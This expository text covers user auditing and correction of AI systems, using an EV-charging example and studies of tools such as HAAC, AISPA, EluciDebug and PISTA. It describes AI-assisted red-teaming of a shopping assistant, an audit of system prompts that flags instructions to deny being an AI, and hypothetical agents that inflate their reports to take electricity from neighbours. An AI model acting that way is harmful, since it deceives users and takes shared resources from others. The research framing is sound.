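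Twitter's cropping was also unusually easy to test. Anyone could post a picture, see the result, swap the two faces and try again. D's household gets one allocation a night, can't hold its neighbours' requests constant, and sees only its own result. Its position is more like that of the small business owners who suspected that Yelp's review filter was biased against businesses that didn't advertise on Yelp. An owner couldn't establish that from one business's reviews, and a large group investigated together.

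### Tools for testing a suspicion

Checking enough outputs to establish a pattern takes time that most people don't have. *End-User Audits* (2022), by Michelle Lam and colleagues, describes IndieLabel, a tool they built to reduce the work of auditing a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The auditor rates a small number of comments, and IndieLabel predicts how that person would rate the rest. It uses collaborative filtering, the technique that online shops use to guess what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers. IndieLabel looks for similar people among those whose ratings are in the scoring program's training data.

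In a simplified example, ratings run from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very toxic), and the auditor and two earlier raters, P and Q, have all rated the same three comments.

| Person | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 4 | 0 | 3 | Not yet rated |
| P | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Over the first three comments, P's ratings differ from the auditor's by a total of 1 point and Q's by 9. If each rater's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + total difference), P's weight is 0.5 and Q's is 0.1. The auditor's predicted rating for comment 4 is then (0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3. If the scoring program gave comment 4 a score of 1, the auditor probably disagrees with that score and should look at the comment. IndieLabel shows auditors the topics and comments where such disagreements are likely, then helps them write a report.

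Lam and colleagues tested the tool with 17 people with no technical background. The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention. For instance, the program often missed veiled hate, and it penalised slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed.

The method saves work by assuming that the auditor resembles someone in the training data. If Q were the only earlier rater, the prediction for comment 4 would be 0, close to the program's score of 1, and the auditor would not see the disagreement. The method therefore works worst for people whose views are missing from the data, who may have the most to complain about. Auditors can check for this problem by rating some of the comments by hand before they rely on the predictions for the rest.

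When one person disagrees with a program's output, the program is not necessarily at fault. WeAudit, a system that Wesley Deng and colleagues built for auditing text-to-image programs, lets other people help judge whether it is. It guides users through six activities: exploring what the program does, inspecting its outputs, reflecting on possible harms, reporting them, discussing the reports and verifying them. Users can also see worked examples and what others have tried.

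*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a field study lasting several weeks, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. AI practitioners considered the users' reports actionable and were interested in using them in their continuing evaluations. Four of the paper's researchers also worked on WeAudit, so this assessment is not independent. Practitioners' interest is also weaker evidence than a repaired system would be.

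### Audits that an organisation or community sets up

PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) is a British project with £3.5 million in funding and more than 30 researchers from seven universities. In February 2026 the researchers released a free, open-source workbench for people without much knowledge of AI. Somebody has to set up the audit and invite people to take part. An audit has four stages, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026).

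1. The instigator, typically an organisation that has built or may buy an AI application, describes it in non-technical language.
2. The instigator invites people who use the application or whom its decisions will affect.
3. Participants identify possible good and bad effects, choose ways to measure them, and pass or fail the application against their own criteria.
4. The instigator collects the results and can use them to plan changes.

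The project's method uses the word "event" instead of "harm", which its designers consider too subjective. In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson define an event as an occurrence that an AI application triggers, that may affect someone or something, and that has metrics attached. Auditors can assess an event's likelihood and magnitude, and whether it is positive or negative. An interactive diagram guides them through the audit by different routes, depending on whether the application is predictive or generative and how much of its workings they can see.

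In the charging scheme, one event might be "a household that asked for electricity gets none". Its likelihood could be the share of nights on which this happens, and its magnitude the number of kilowatt-hours the household went without. Whether the event is positive or negative depends on who is asked. On the original night, for example, C received 8 kWh that it would have lost if D's agent had reported 28 pence. An audit of a shared system therefore has to record whom each event helps and harms. O'Hara and colleagues describe their framework as early-stage and have not yet tested it across different fields.

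*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the project's evidence. It describes workshops with 17 people without AI expertise, including patient representatives, teachers and parents. The participants considered two applications. NHS Scotland uses one to predict who is likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other is a prototype that analyses children's speech to help specialists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

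All the participants thought that affected people should be involved in developing AI applications, ideally from the design stage. They wanted a clear explanation of an application's aims (a purpose explanation) and to know who was running the audit. They readily identified possible effects, some of which Di Campli San Vito and colleagues report were missing from existing lists of AI risks and harms. Measuring the effects was much harder. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) adds that participants struggled to do this alone but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics. They also felt constrained by having to pass or fail an application, and asked for a third option for effects that fit neither verdict.

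The study shows that lay people can suggest what an audit should look for, but not whether they can establish that a suspected fault exists, because they were considering potential effects. The workbench also gives whoever starts an audit a lot of control. A charging operator using it could invite only A and B, who usually do well under the operator's rule, and would itself decide what to do about the results.

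Even a well-chosen group may not agree on what counts as a fault. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. Half had come across bias in AI-generated teaching material. One had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year and found that it had confused two about Maui, a figure in Hawaiian legend.

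The researchers showed the educators a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, which an AI had written for children in Honolulu. Most found it offensive because of the role of pineapple plantations in Hawai'i's colonisation, but some in one workshop saw no bias. In the same workshop, nobody recognised the name of a traditional bamboo stamp that an AI had drawn wrongly, so they had no way to notice the mistake. If these auditors had decided by vote, people who lacked the relevant knowledge could have outvoted those who had it.

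The educators proposed tools that would trace an output's sources, show which perspectives it included or left out, and flag problems. Traditional stories exist in several versions, so besides citations, the educators wanted to know who had written a source and who had taught its author. Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas in a design that sends uncertain reports to more experienced members of the community, but they have not tested it. Participants in different workshops disagreed about who should run such a system. Those in one favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government or political involvement, and those in a third were interested in letting each school decide.

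### Pooling records from a market

A teacher can judge a story by reading it, but a driver who earns less this month than last can't tell from their own records alone whether the platform has changed its pay, demand has fallen, or other drivers are doing better. Drivers have to pool their records to find out.

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and Datta (2025) worked with Uber drivers and trade union organisers in the UK, where people have a legal right to obtain data about themselves. They analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers from before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies prices and pay from trip to trip. Afterwards, drivers' pay was lower and Uber's share was higher. Drivers also waited longer for jobs, their work and pay were less predictable, and earnings varied more between drivers.

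A driver might have noticed the longer waits, but no single driver's records could have revealed the growing inequality. A comparison over time doesn't show how much of the change dynamic pricing caused, since the number of drivers or the demand for rides might have changed too. Drivers who take part in such an audit may also differ from those who don't. Even so, a pattern across 258 drivers is much harder to dismiss as bad luck than one driver's experience.

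*FairFare* (2025) describes a web tool that makes this kind of pooling easier. Drivers can share their data without installing any software, and the tool collects both what they earned and what the riders paid. With these two figures, an auditor can work out the platform's take rate, the share of the fare that it keeps:

take rate = (rider's fare − driver's pay) ÷ rider's fare

Suppose one rider pays £20 and the driver gets £13, while another pays £10 and the driver gets £8. The platform's take rates are 35% and 20%, which average 27.5%, but it keeps £9 of the total £30, which is 30%. Both figures are correct, so auditors should report which one they used. The organisers who advised FairFare's designers wanted totals and averages that they could defend to lawmakers. They expected drivers to benefit mainly from campaigning together, and less from making better decisions on their own.

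Pooling could also expose the hidden bonus from the earlier example, in which the operator adds 5 pence to the reports of A and B because both households are on its premium tariff. Suppose the households request the same amounts on three more nights.

| Night | Reports from A, B, C and D (pence) | Allocation under the stated rule (kWh) | Actual allocation (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 25, 27, 10 | 12, 8, 10, 0 | 12, 10, 8, 0 |
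| 2 | 18, 28, 26, 21 | 2, 10, 10, 8 | 10, 10, 10, 0 |
| 3 | 20, 15, 24, 29 | 12, 0, 10, 8 | 12, 0, 10, 8 |

C and D have the most reason to complain, but they will find nothing wrong if they compare only their own records. C got 8 kWh on the first night and D got nothing on the second, which the stated rule allows if A and B reported higher values. A's records for the second night would show that the rule was broken, because A reported 18 pence and received 10 kWh, while D reported 21 pence and received nothing.

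However, the bonus gave A an extra 8 kWh that night, so A may not want to share the evidence. Uber's drivers compete for jobs but share an interest in how much the company takes from each fare, whereas the households are competing for the same 30 kWh. Users in this position may need an independent organisation to collect everyone's records in confidence, and it may have trouble getting them from whoever benefits from the fault.

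### AI that helps the auditor

People who want to test a system may not know what to try, and AI can give them ideas. Park and colleagues built HAAC, a system in which several AI agents assist a human auditor. One suggests messages that might make the target system fail. After the conversation, another flags possible failures and a third drafts a report. The auditor chooses what to send, reads the replies and makes the final decision on what counts as a failure. A fourth agent groups the finished reports for the practitioners responsible for the target system.

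In February 2026, 71 students used HAAC to look for failures in an AI shopping assistant. Most had no experience of this kind of testing. They worked for 12 minutes with the AI agents' help and 12 minutes without it, and about half did the unassisted part first.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts, all auditors together | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
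| Mean number of strategies each auditor tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts that auditors rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The effect of AI help varied widely among students. With it, 30 had a higher success rate and six had a lower one, while the other 35 had no success either way. The students also decided what counted as a success, and in the assisted part they could see the AI's opinion. Some of the increase may therefore come from students calling more replies failures, not from the replies being worse. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts should judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI help.

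There is good reason to suspect that the AI influenced the students' reports. The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and in 264 of those the student reported the same type of failure as the agent. Students also submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged, much as people accept AI advice in other settings. Yet they counted only 51 attempts as successes, so by their own judgment at least 224 of the flagged attempts were not successes. Either the agent raised many false alarms or the students kept its labels without much thought, and we can't tell which from these figures.

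The suggested messages broadened what each student tried, but not what the group covered. Without AI help, the students as a group had already tried every strategy and looked for every type of failure on the researchers' lists. With help, more students tried the rarer strategies. Six said that the suggestions had steered their own ideas, and one began writing messages in a similar style. This influence matters because user audits depend on people bringing different experiences. HAAC's agents and the shopping assistant also ran on versions of the same model, Gemini 2.5, so they could share blind spots that a person might not have.

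Park and colleagues then interviewed four industry practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online commerce. To act on a list of failures, they also needed to know what the audit had covered, who had taken part, and how many attempts had succeeded and failed. They wanted to check a repair by repeating the successful attack under the same conditions. One practitioner prioritized the most common failures, another the most severe, and a third privacy, fairness and policy problems, however rare.

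They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents. A drop in reported failures may mean that the shopping assistant has improved, but it may also mean that the agent that detects failures has changed or that the suggested attacks are out of date. Park and colleagues therefore recommend that audit records include the version of every agent involved and what the human auditor accepted or changed. A complaint from household D that "the car was empty again" would be much easier to act on with the date, the report from the household's agent and the version of the rule attached.

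### Checking the instructions behind a product

Many AI products follow a system prompt that users never see. Developers use it to instruct the language model before any conversation begins, for example on what to refuse or how to describe itself. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and agents, in *AISPA*.

They rated each relevant instruction as protective, problematic or irrelevant on eight subjects: whether the AI reveals that it is an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe actions, the user's freedom from manipulation, refusal of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. For example, "NEVER lie or make things up" counts as protective, and an instruction to deny being an AI as problematic.

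The audit had three rounds. First, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed labels broadly so that few would be missed. Six trained annotators then removed proposals that the text did not support and added any that the model had missed. Three experts reviewed the resulting labels and kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed. Requiring unanimity makes false accusations less likely, but the audit probably undercounts problems as a result. The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including one that told the AI never to suggest ending a conversation.

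All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction, though only 21 covered all eight subjects. Thirty-four products (39%) had at least one problematic instruction. The average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from a peak of 67% in early 2025 to 29% by the end of that year.

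These counts need caution. The abstract refers to 3,249 instructions, but the description of the final dataset gives 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages. The prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed material, and the researchers could not confirm that companies were still using them. Longer prompts have more room for protective instructions, and a product may not follow the instructions in its prompt. Anthropic's products had the most protective instructions and the fewest problematic ones, but Anthropic also made the model that proposed the labels. The model may have favoured Anthropic's products, although the human reviewers would have caught some of this.

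AISPA is an audit done on users' behalf. Its designers based the standard on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and trained people applied it. A household could still use the results to choose a personal agent. But the method excludes instructions that are essential to a product's function, because it treats them as design decisions. It would therefore exclude "Serve the highest reported value first", the rule that left D's car empty.

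### What user audits cost and whom they miss

Many affected people never get the chance to take part. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that 58% of the practitioners surveyed had involved typical end users. Only 11% had involved people who are affected by a system without using it, although 32% said their system affected such people. In the charging scheme, such a person might rely on D's car for lifts to hospital but have no account with the operator. Audits that start on social media have a similar gap because they depend on people who post and have followers.

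Auditing also takes work, and the operator often gets it free. In the HAAC study, the students spent a combined 14.2 hours on each half of the experiment, or about 77 minutes per reported success without AI help and 17 minutes with it. The people who tested Twitter's cropping program were not paid. The educators in Hawai'i each received a $40 gift card for a one-hour workshop, but some felt they had to double-check everything an AI produced for their classes. The tools they proposed would add more work, because somebody would have to maintain a collection of trusted sources.

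Some of this work is also unpleasant, because auditors looking for hateful or dangerous outputs have to read them and may have to think up harmful requests to provoke them. An AI agent can write those requests, but in HAAC the auditor still reads the replies. People from groups insulted in a system's outputs may be best at spotting the insults, so relying on their expertise can expose them to more abuse.

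False alarms become more likely as more people look for faults. Suppose 200 households in a larger, perfectly fair scheme each check their records with a test that wrongly signals a fault 5% of the time. On average, ten will get a false alarm. If those ten post their results and the other 190 say nothing, the scheme will look unfair. To help prevent this, auditors can record the checks that found nothing, as HAAC does when it shows practitioners the failed attempts. They can also repeat the test on new nights, when on average fewer than one of the ten households would get a second false alarm.

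Missed faults are hard to count because nobody knows how many faults exist. HAAC's students covered every strategy on the researchers' list, but that list could not include kinds of faults nobody had thought of. More auditors will help only if they don't all check the same things.

### From one model to several agents

Most of these tools examine one model at a time. IndieLabel compares a person's ratings with one program's scores, the students in the HAAC study mostly sent single messages to one shopping assistant, and AISPA reads each product's instructions separately. Any of them could help D check its own agent, but none would show that ten thousand heating programs, each with sensible instructions, will all switch on at two in the morning.

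Testing by trial and error also becomes harder when agents share something scarce. A strange question to a shopping assistant doesn't affect other customers, but if D's household sends a false report of 32 pence to see what happens, it may take electricity that C needs. Researchers sometimes audit websites with fake accounts, and fake households in the charging scheme would do even more damage. Running such tests on a copy of the operator's program with stored requests would be safer, provided the operator allows it. But the test would show only how the program responds, not how other households' agents might change their reports in response to D's new behaviour.

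Pooled records carry over best to multiagent systems, because they show what happened to each party whatever mix of agents and rules caused it. But in a shared scheme, users can also exploit these records to gain an advantage over each other. If D learns that C usually reports about 26 pence, D's agent could report 27 whenever D wanted to be served first, and C's agent could respond in kind. Delaying the records' release or publishing only the comparisons that break the stated rule would help.

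Pooling can also show a household that it has been blaming the wrong party. Suppose D compares results with 20 other households in a larger scheme, and all 20 received what the operator's rule promised for the values their agents reported. Ten of them use the same make of agent as D, and most of those ten find that it reports far less than a charge is worth to them. The operator's program is then probably not at fault. The households can report the pattern to the agent's maker, but in the meantime their agents still misjudge what they need.

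## Correcting one's own agent

D's household can correct its agent without waiting for the agent's maker. The agent works for the household alone, so the household can tell it that 10 pence was wrong. The complaint "The car was empty this morning and I needed it" could lead to at least four different corrections, depending on what the household means.

| Correction | What the household tells its agent | What changes | What can go wrong |
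|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an action | "Report 28 pence tonight" | One report | The agent goes back to 10 pence tomorrow |
| Stating a preference | "Having the car charged matters more than you assumed" | The agent's later estimates | The agent adjusts too little, or on the wrong nights |
| Setting a limit | "Never report less than 22 pence before a working day" | Every report the limit covers, whatever the agent estimates | The car takes electricity it doesn't need when someone is ill at home |
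| Changing the goal | "Have the car ready for tomorrow first, and save money second" | What the agent tries to achieve | Other decisions change too, including ones the household liked |

A limit can restrict only the agent's own actions. The household can forbid low reports, but the agent cannot obey "never leave the car empty", because the operator's program decides who gets electricity. The household may also be unable to change the agent's goals. If the maker trained the agent to lower bills and provided no setting to change this, the household would have to keep overriding the results.

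### Turning the explanation into a control

Most explanations give people little to do. Mansi and Riedl examined survey papers and found only seven distinct actions that users could take within an explanation's interface, and six outside it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposes that people should make corrections in the explanation itself. The program shows what led to its prediction, and the user corrects any errors on the same screen.

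For users to correct a program, its explanation has to be truthful and cover everything the program uses, without overwhelming them. Users must be able to undo a correction, since it may make the program worse. The program must also apply every correction and show its effect, however small. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when the thermostat seemed to ignore it.

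Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. A chart lists the words it uses, with bars for how strongly each word suggests either sport. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down. For each word, the program estimates how likely it is to appear in messages about a given sport:

probability of the word = (*p* + *F*) ÷ (sum of *p* + sum of *F*)

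*F* is the number of times the word appears in the messages about that sport that the program has learned from. *p* is a number of imaginary extra appearances, normally 1, so that a word that has not yet appeared does not get a probability of zero. The sums run over all the words the program uses. Dragging a bar up increases *p*, which works as a Bayesian prior, an assumption the program starts with before it uses the data.

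Suppose the program uses ten words, which appear 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and "goalie" appears once. The program also gives each word one imaginary appearance, so the probability of "goalie" is (1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 40), or 4%. If a user raises *p*, the number of imaginary appearances, to 11 for "goalie", the probability becomes (11 + 1) ÷ (20 + 40), or 20%. If the program later learns from ten times as many messages with the same mix of words, the probability falls to (11 + 10) ÷ (20 + 400), or 5%, and the correction has almost vanished. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the imaginary appearances in proportion to the real ones, so the calculation becomes (110 + 10) ÷ (200 + 400), which is still 20%.

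D's correction could fade in the same way if its agent kept learning from evenings when nobody plugged in the car. But if the correction stays at full strength, it will go on shaping reports after someone in the household changes jobs and stops driving to work. The agent could ask every few months whether the correction still applies.

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The program started with only ten labelled messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Some used a version that gave no explanations and let them correct it only by labelling messages as hockey or baseball. F1, the accuracy score in the table, is 1 when the program puts every message in the right folder.

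| Measure | Labels only (37 people) | EluciDebug (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Accuracy with the short word list people worked with | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy if the program used every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of how the program worked, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The third row shows that labelling alone can produce the better program when people label a great many messages and the program uses every word. People using EluciDebug improved their program more with each action, so their method suits cases where examples are scarce. D's household has few examples because it gets one allocation a night and would need six months to collect 182.

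The 52% gain in understanding came mostly from words with no obvious link to either sport. Even with an explanation on screen, people scored only 1.8 out of 8 on how the number of messages in each folder affected predictions. A household might likewise find the 10 pence easily but not understand how its agent weighs a month of past evenings.

EluciDebug's users also had a right answer to aim for, because whether a message is about hockey doesn't depend on who reads it. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) extends explanatory debugging to "fairness bugs", where a system's behaviour doesn't match a user's expectations of fairness. Users may have different expectations, so a change that fixes a bug for one user can create one for another.

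### Correcting an agent while it works

An agent that acts in several steps can make an early mistake and build on it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an assistant for Microsoft Excel that lets people step in before that happens.

1. PISTA lists the actions it plans to take and the choices it has assumed, such as how to treat missing values. The user can change this list.
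2. It pauses whenever it changes data or a formula, or makes a decision that later steps depend on. It explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills.
3. The user can ask about the step or correct it in ordinary language. PISTA then revises only that step.
4. If later steps depend on what the user changed, PISTA creates a new branch and works them out again. It keeps the original branch, so the user can compare the two and go back.

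An earlier trial with eight people led to the branches. The participants liked correcting single steps, but five hesitated because they could not predict what else would change.

Sixteen people then did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent of the same ability, which made all its changes at once and summarised them.

| Measure | Ordinary agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of task requirements met | 0.50 | 0.53 |
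| Mean number of problems detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Mean length of an instruction, in words | 27.6 | 12.9 |
| Mean number of points in people's explanations of what the agent did | 2.94 | 4.38 |

People wrote much shorter instructions with PISTA and gave fuller explanations of its work (p = 0.015). They also wrote fewer instructions with PISTA than with the ordinary agent, which averaged 4.00, though the paper gives two different averages for PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19. Fifteen of the 16 people used the branches, but only six opened the display of formulas and cell ranges.

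However, the finished spreadsheets were hardly better. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet, but this rests largely on what participants said, and the count of problems includes some that PISTA pointed out. People also trusted PISTA more, and one participant felt less need to check its work thoroughly as a result. The added trust is not obviously an improvement, since the work was of about the same quality. The participants were aged 21 to 31, mostly graduate students, and three quarters of them used language models often or always.

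D's agent could work in a similar way. It reads the household's calendar, concludes that nobody will drive tomorrow, values a kilowatt-hour at 10 pence and sends its request. If the household corrects the conclusion about driving, the agent can redo the later steps and arrive at 28 pence. But it cannot show whether the car would then be charged, which is what the household most wants to see, because that depends on the other households' requests. The household must also make the correction before the operator allocates the electricity, because charging C's car, unlike a change to a spreadsheet, cannot be undone.

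### Learning from objections

Few people would want to approve every step every evening, so an agent could learn from the occasional complaint. Suppose D's agent considers only two possible values of a kilowatt-hour to the household, 10 pence and 28 pence. It gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and reports the more likely one. It also assumes a probability of 0.1 that the household would object to receiving nothing if the value is 10 pence, and 0.6 if it is 28 pence.

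Bayes' rule gives the new probability of 28 pence after an objection:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6

If 100 households were in this position, 20 would value the charge at 28 pence, and 12 of them would object. The other 80 would value it at 10 pence, and 8 of them would object. So 12 of the 20 objections would come from households that value the charge at 28 pence.

The agent now reports 28 pence, and D gets its full 8 kWh the next time the other requests are the same. D may still get nothing on some nights, such as when only 12 kWh is available and A takes all of it at 30 pence. A second objection on such a night raises the probability to (0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 0.9.

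Under the same assumptions, the household's silence is also evidence that the value is 10 pence rather than 28, because the probability of silence is 0.9 at 10 pence and 0.4 at 28.

| What the household does after nights without a charge | Probability of 28 pence | Agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Has not yet had such a night | 0.2 | 10 pence |
| Objects | 0.6 | 28 pence |
| Objects twice | 0.9 | 28 pence |
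| Says nothing | 0.1 | 10 pence |
| Says nothing, then objects | 0.4 | 10 pence |

Once a household has been silent for one night, an objection no longer changes the report. The agent has treated the silence as evidence that the charge was worth little, but the household may have been away or may not have known that it could object. An agent should count silence only when it knows that the household has seen the result. People also differ in how readily they complain, so an agent that used the same values, 0.1 and 0.6, for everyone would serve patient households worst.

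The agent also can't tell from an objection alone what the household objects to. D's household might value the charge at only 10 pence and still object to a scheme that puts the highest value first. With only two possibilities to choose from, the agent would take the objection as evidence for 28 pence and raise the household's bid under the scheme it opposes. To avoid this, the agent could ask whether it got the value wrong or the household dislikes how the scheme works, and change its estimate only in the first case.

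### Whether user controls do what they promise

A household that presses a button marked "this was wrong" can't easily tell whether it had any effect. Researchers have tested such controls mostly on video recommendations, where many people want to see less of some kinds of video.

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports a randomised experiment that Mozilla ran on YouTube with data from 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the user had rejected. It found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. A YouTube spokesperson replied that the study did not take into account how YouTube's systems work (Bonggolto, *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*).

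The same "Not interested" button performed much better in a later test. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used programs that imitated YouTube users. Each program watched many videos on one topic, then tried to get rid of that topic by repeatedly using a single control. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. But 44% of the people the researchers surveyed did not know the button existed.

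The 11% and the 88% measure different things, so both may be right. Mozilla looked for videos similar to a rejected one, while Liu and colleagues measured how much of the homepage a whole topic took up. The programs were also more consistent than people, who may reject one video and watch a similar one the next day.

An experiment on TikTok supports the idea that consistency matters. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) developed a way to clone an account's viewing history, so that several accounts could start out the same and then behave differently. They trained accounts to receive videos on cooking, fitness or sports betting. Some clones then skipped every video on the topic, while others used the "Not Interested" button on those videos. Both methods reduced how often the topic appeared, and the button usually worked better, although TikTok hides it in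 the "Share" menu or behind a long press. When clones resumed watching the topic, it often came to dominate their feeds again, though less often for sports betting.

Whether that return is a fault depends on what the person meant. If they were tired of cooking videos, they were stating a preference, and the program should adjust when their taste changes. But someone trying to stop gambling has set a limit, which they want to hold even when they are tempted to watch. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that TikTok treats the button as evidence, which later viewing can outweigh. D's household would have the same problem if it told its agent to charge the car before working days, and the agent relaxed that requirement because nobody had driven on the last three working days.

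Newer tools let people say what they want in ordinary language. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested *Compass*, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users name something they want to see more of or avoid, and Compass drafts a list of what that covers. It prompts users for input on videos it is uncertain about, and proposes new preferences based on their behaviour. It changes the feed directly by inserting and removing videos, and indirectly by simulating viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm.

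Fifteen people took part for ten days. Some used Compass, and others used a version in which they had to start every change themselves.

| Measure | Users start every change | Compass |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 20.3% | 49.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 21.0% | 58.7% |
| Mean number of times each person refined a preference | 0.14 | 11.50 |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 83.2 | 84.1 |

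The comparison group could also state preferences, so that ability cannot explain the difference. People in that group rarely revisited their preferences or asked the tool to realign the feed, and some forgot it was there. The groups were very small, but the result fits the surveys and the TikTok experiment. A control that people must remember to use will do little, even if it works when they use it.

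Compass also gets its results without YouTube's cooperation, partly by sending signals about videos the user never chose to watch. In a video feed, this probably does little harm to anyone else. But if a personal agent sent an operator false signals to get its owner more electricity, it would leave less for the neighbours.

D's household could test its own agent much as Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok. The agent is a program, so its maker could let the household copy it, correct only one copy, and run both on data from last month's evenings. If the two copies send the same reports, the correction did nothing. If their reports differ for a week and then converge, the correction has faded.

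### When a correction costs someone else

When D's objection succeeds, C's allocation falls from 8 kWh to 0, although C's household and its agent did nothing differently. The change is an improvement by the scheme's own standard, but C sees only that the car has not been charged.

C's household may then object too. If its agent responds by raising its report from 20 to 29 pence, C will get 10 kWh, D will keep its 8, and B will get nothing. The shortage will have moved from D to C and then to B, and each agent will have done what its owner asked.

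Households can also object strategically. Suppose a charge is worth only 10 pence per kilowatt-hour to D, but the household has learned that complaints get results. One objection moves 8 kWh from C to D, though the electricity is worth 160 pence to C and only 80 pence to D. Stein and Yazdanpanah warn that people may misrepresent their preferences for personal benefit when a system allocates resources by preference. D's household doesn't even have to state a false figure, since its agent wrongly infers from the objection that the charge is worth more.

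The agent could learn to discount such complaints. If the household objects just as often when the value is 10 pence as when it is 28, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of 28 pence at 0.2, however many objections the agent receives. But the agent has little reason to discount them, because in Stein and Yazdanpanah's design it acts mainly for its owner's benefit, and an exaggerated report gets the owner more electricity.

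The operator could remove the temptation by charging D the 160 pence that C loses. A household that values the 8 kWh at 80 pence would then not ask for it, while one that values it at 224 pence still would. But the charge would be a new rule for all four households, and it would be hardest on those with the least money.

### Soft ethics and personal settings

Exaggerating to get a full battery may be selfish without being illegal. That makes it a matter of soft ethics, the choices within the law that Stein and Yazdanpanah want users to make for their own systems.

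One reason to leave such choices to users is that a law can't anticipate what every household cares about. People who want their car to wait for wind power, even at some inconvenience, also shouldn't need anyone's permission. D's household might tell its agent to give way whenever a neighbour has a medical need. But if no law or contract forbids it, a household could also tell its agent to add 10 pence to every report.

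The main objection to personal ethical settings is that other people bear the consequences. Suppose A, B and C all choose the extra 10 pence, and D chooses honesty. The reports are then 40, 35, 30 and 28 pence, and D gets nothing, although only A values the electricity more than D does. If D exaggerates too, its report rises to 38 pence and the allocation is the same as if everyone had been honest, but D can't return to honesty alone without losing its charge. Stein and Yazdanpanah also require a citizen-centric system to make fair and equitable decisions. This might rule out the extra 10 pence, but they don't say which personal settings would be unfair.

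A defender of personal settings can reply that people's lawful choices affect others all the time. For example, anyone who runs a washing machine at six in the evening adds to the demand everyone shares. This is a fair point when the effect is spread over ten thousand households, but it is less convincing when C loses its whole charge.

A better reply is that somebody still chooses how an agent without ethical settings behaves. If D's household can't decide whether its agent exaggerates, the agent's maker will decide for every customer, perhaps without telling them. Removing the setting would therefore take the choice away from the citizen without removing the effect on other people.

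Another reply is to allow only some settings. Forbidding every setting that takes electricity from someone else would be too strict, because it would rule out D's honest correction from 10 pence to 28, which took electricity from C. Unlike the extra 10 pence, the correction made D's report true, and the scheme needs true reports to send electricity where it is worth most. On this view, each household should be free to say what a charge is worth to it and when it would rather give way, but not to inflate its reports. This seems the most defensible version of Stein and Yazdanpanah's proposal for a shared system. It also means honesty can't be left as a personal setting, and D has no power to require it of A, B and C.

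## Changing the rules that everyone shares

Some household will still come last, however well D's household corrects its agent. Once D's agent reports 28 pence, C's car stays empty on a night like the first. Households that want every car to get something have to change the operator's rule, and the new rule will apply to all four households, including any that opposed it.

To turn many people's feedback into one rule, someone collects what people want, combines their answers into a single decision, puts that decision into the program and checks what the program does. The cycle then repeats, because people will have views on the new results.

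### Choosing a guaranteed minimum

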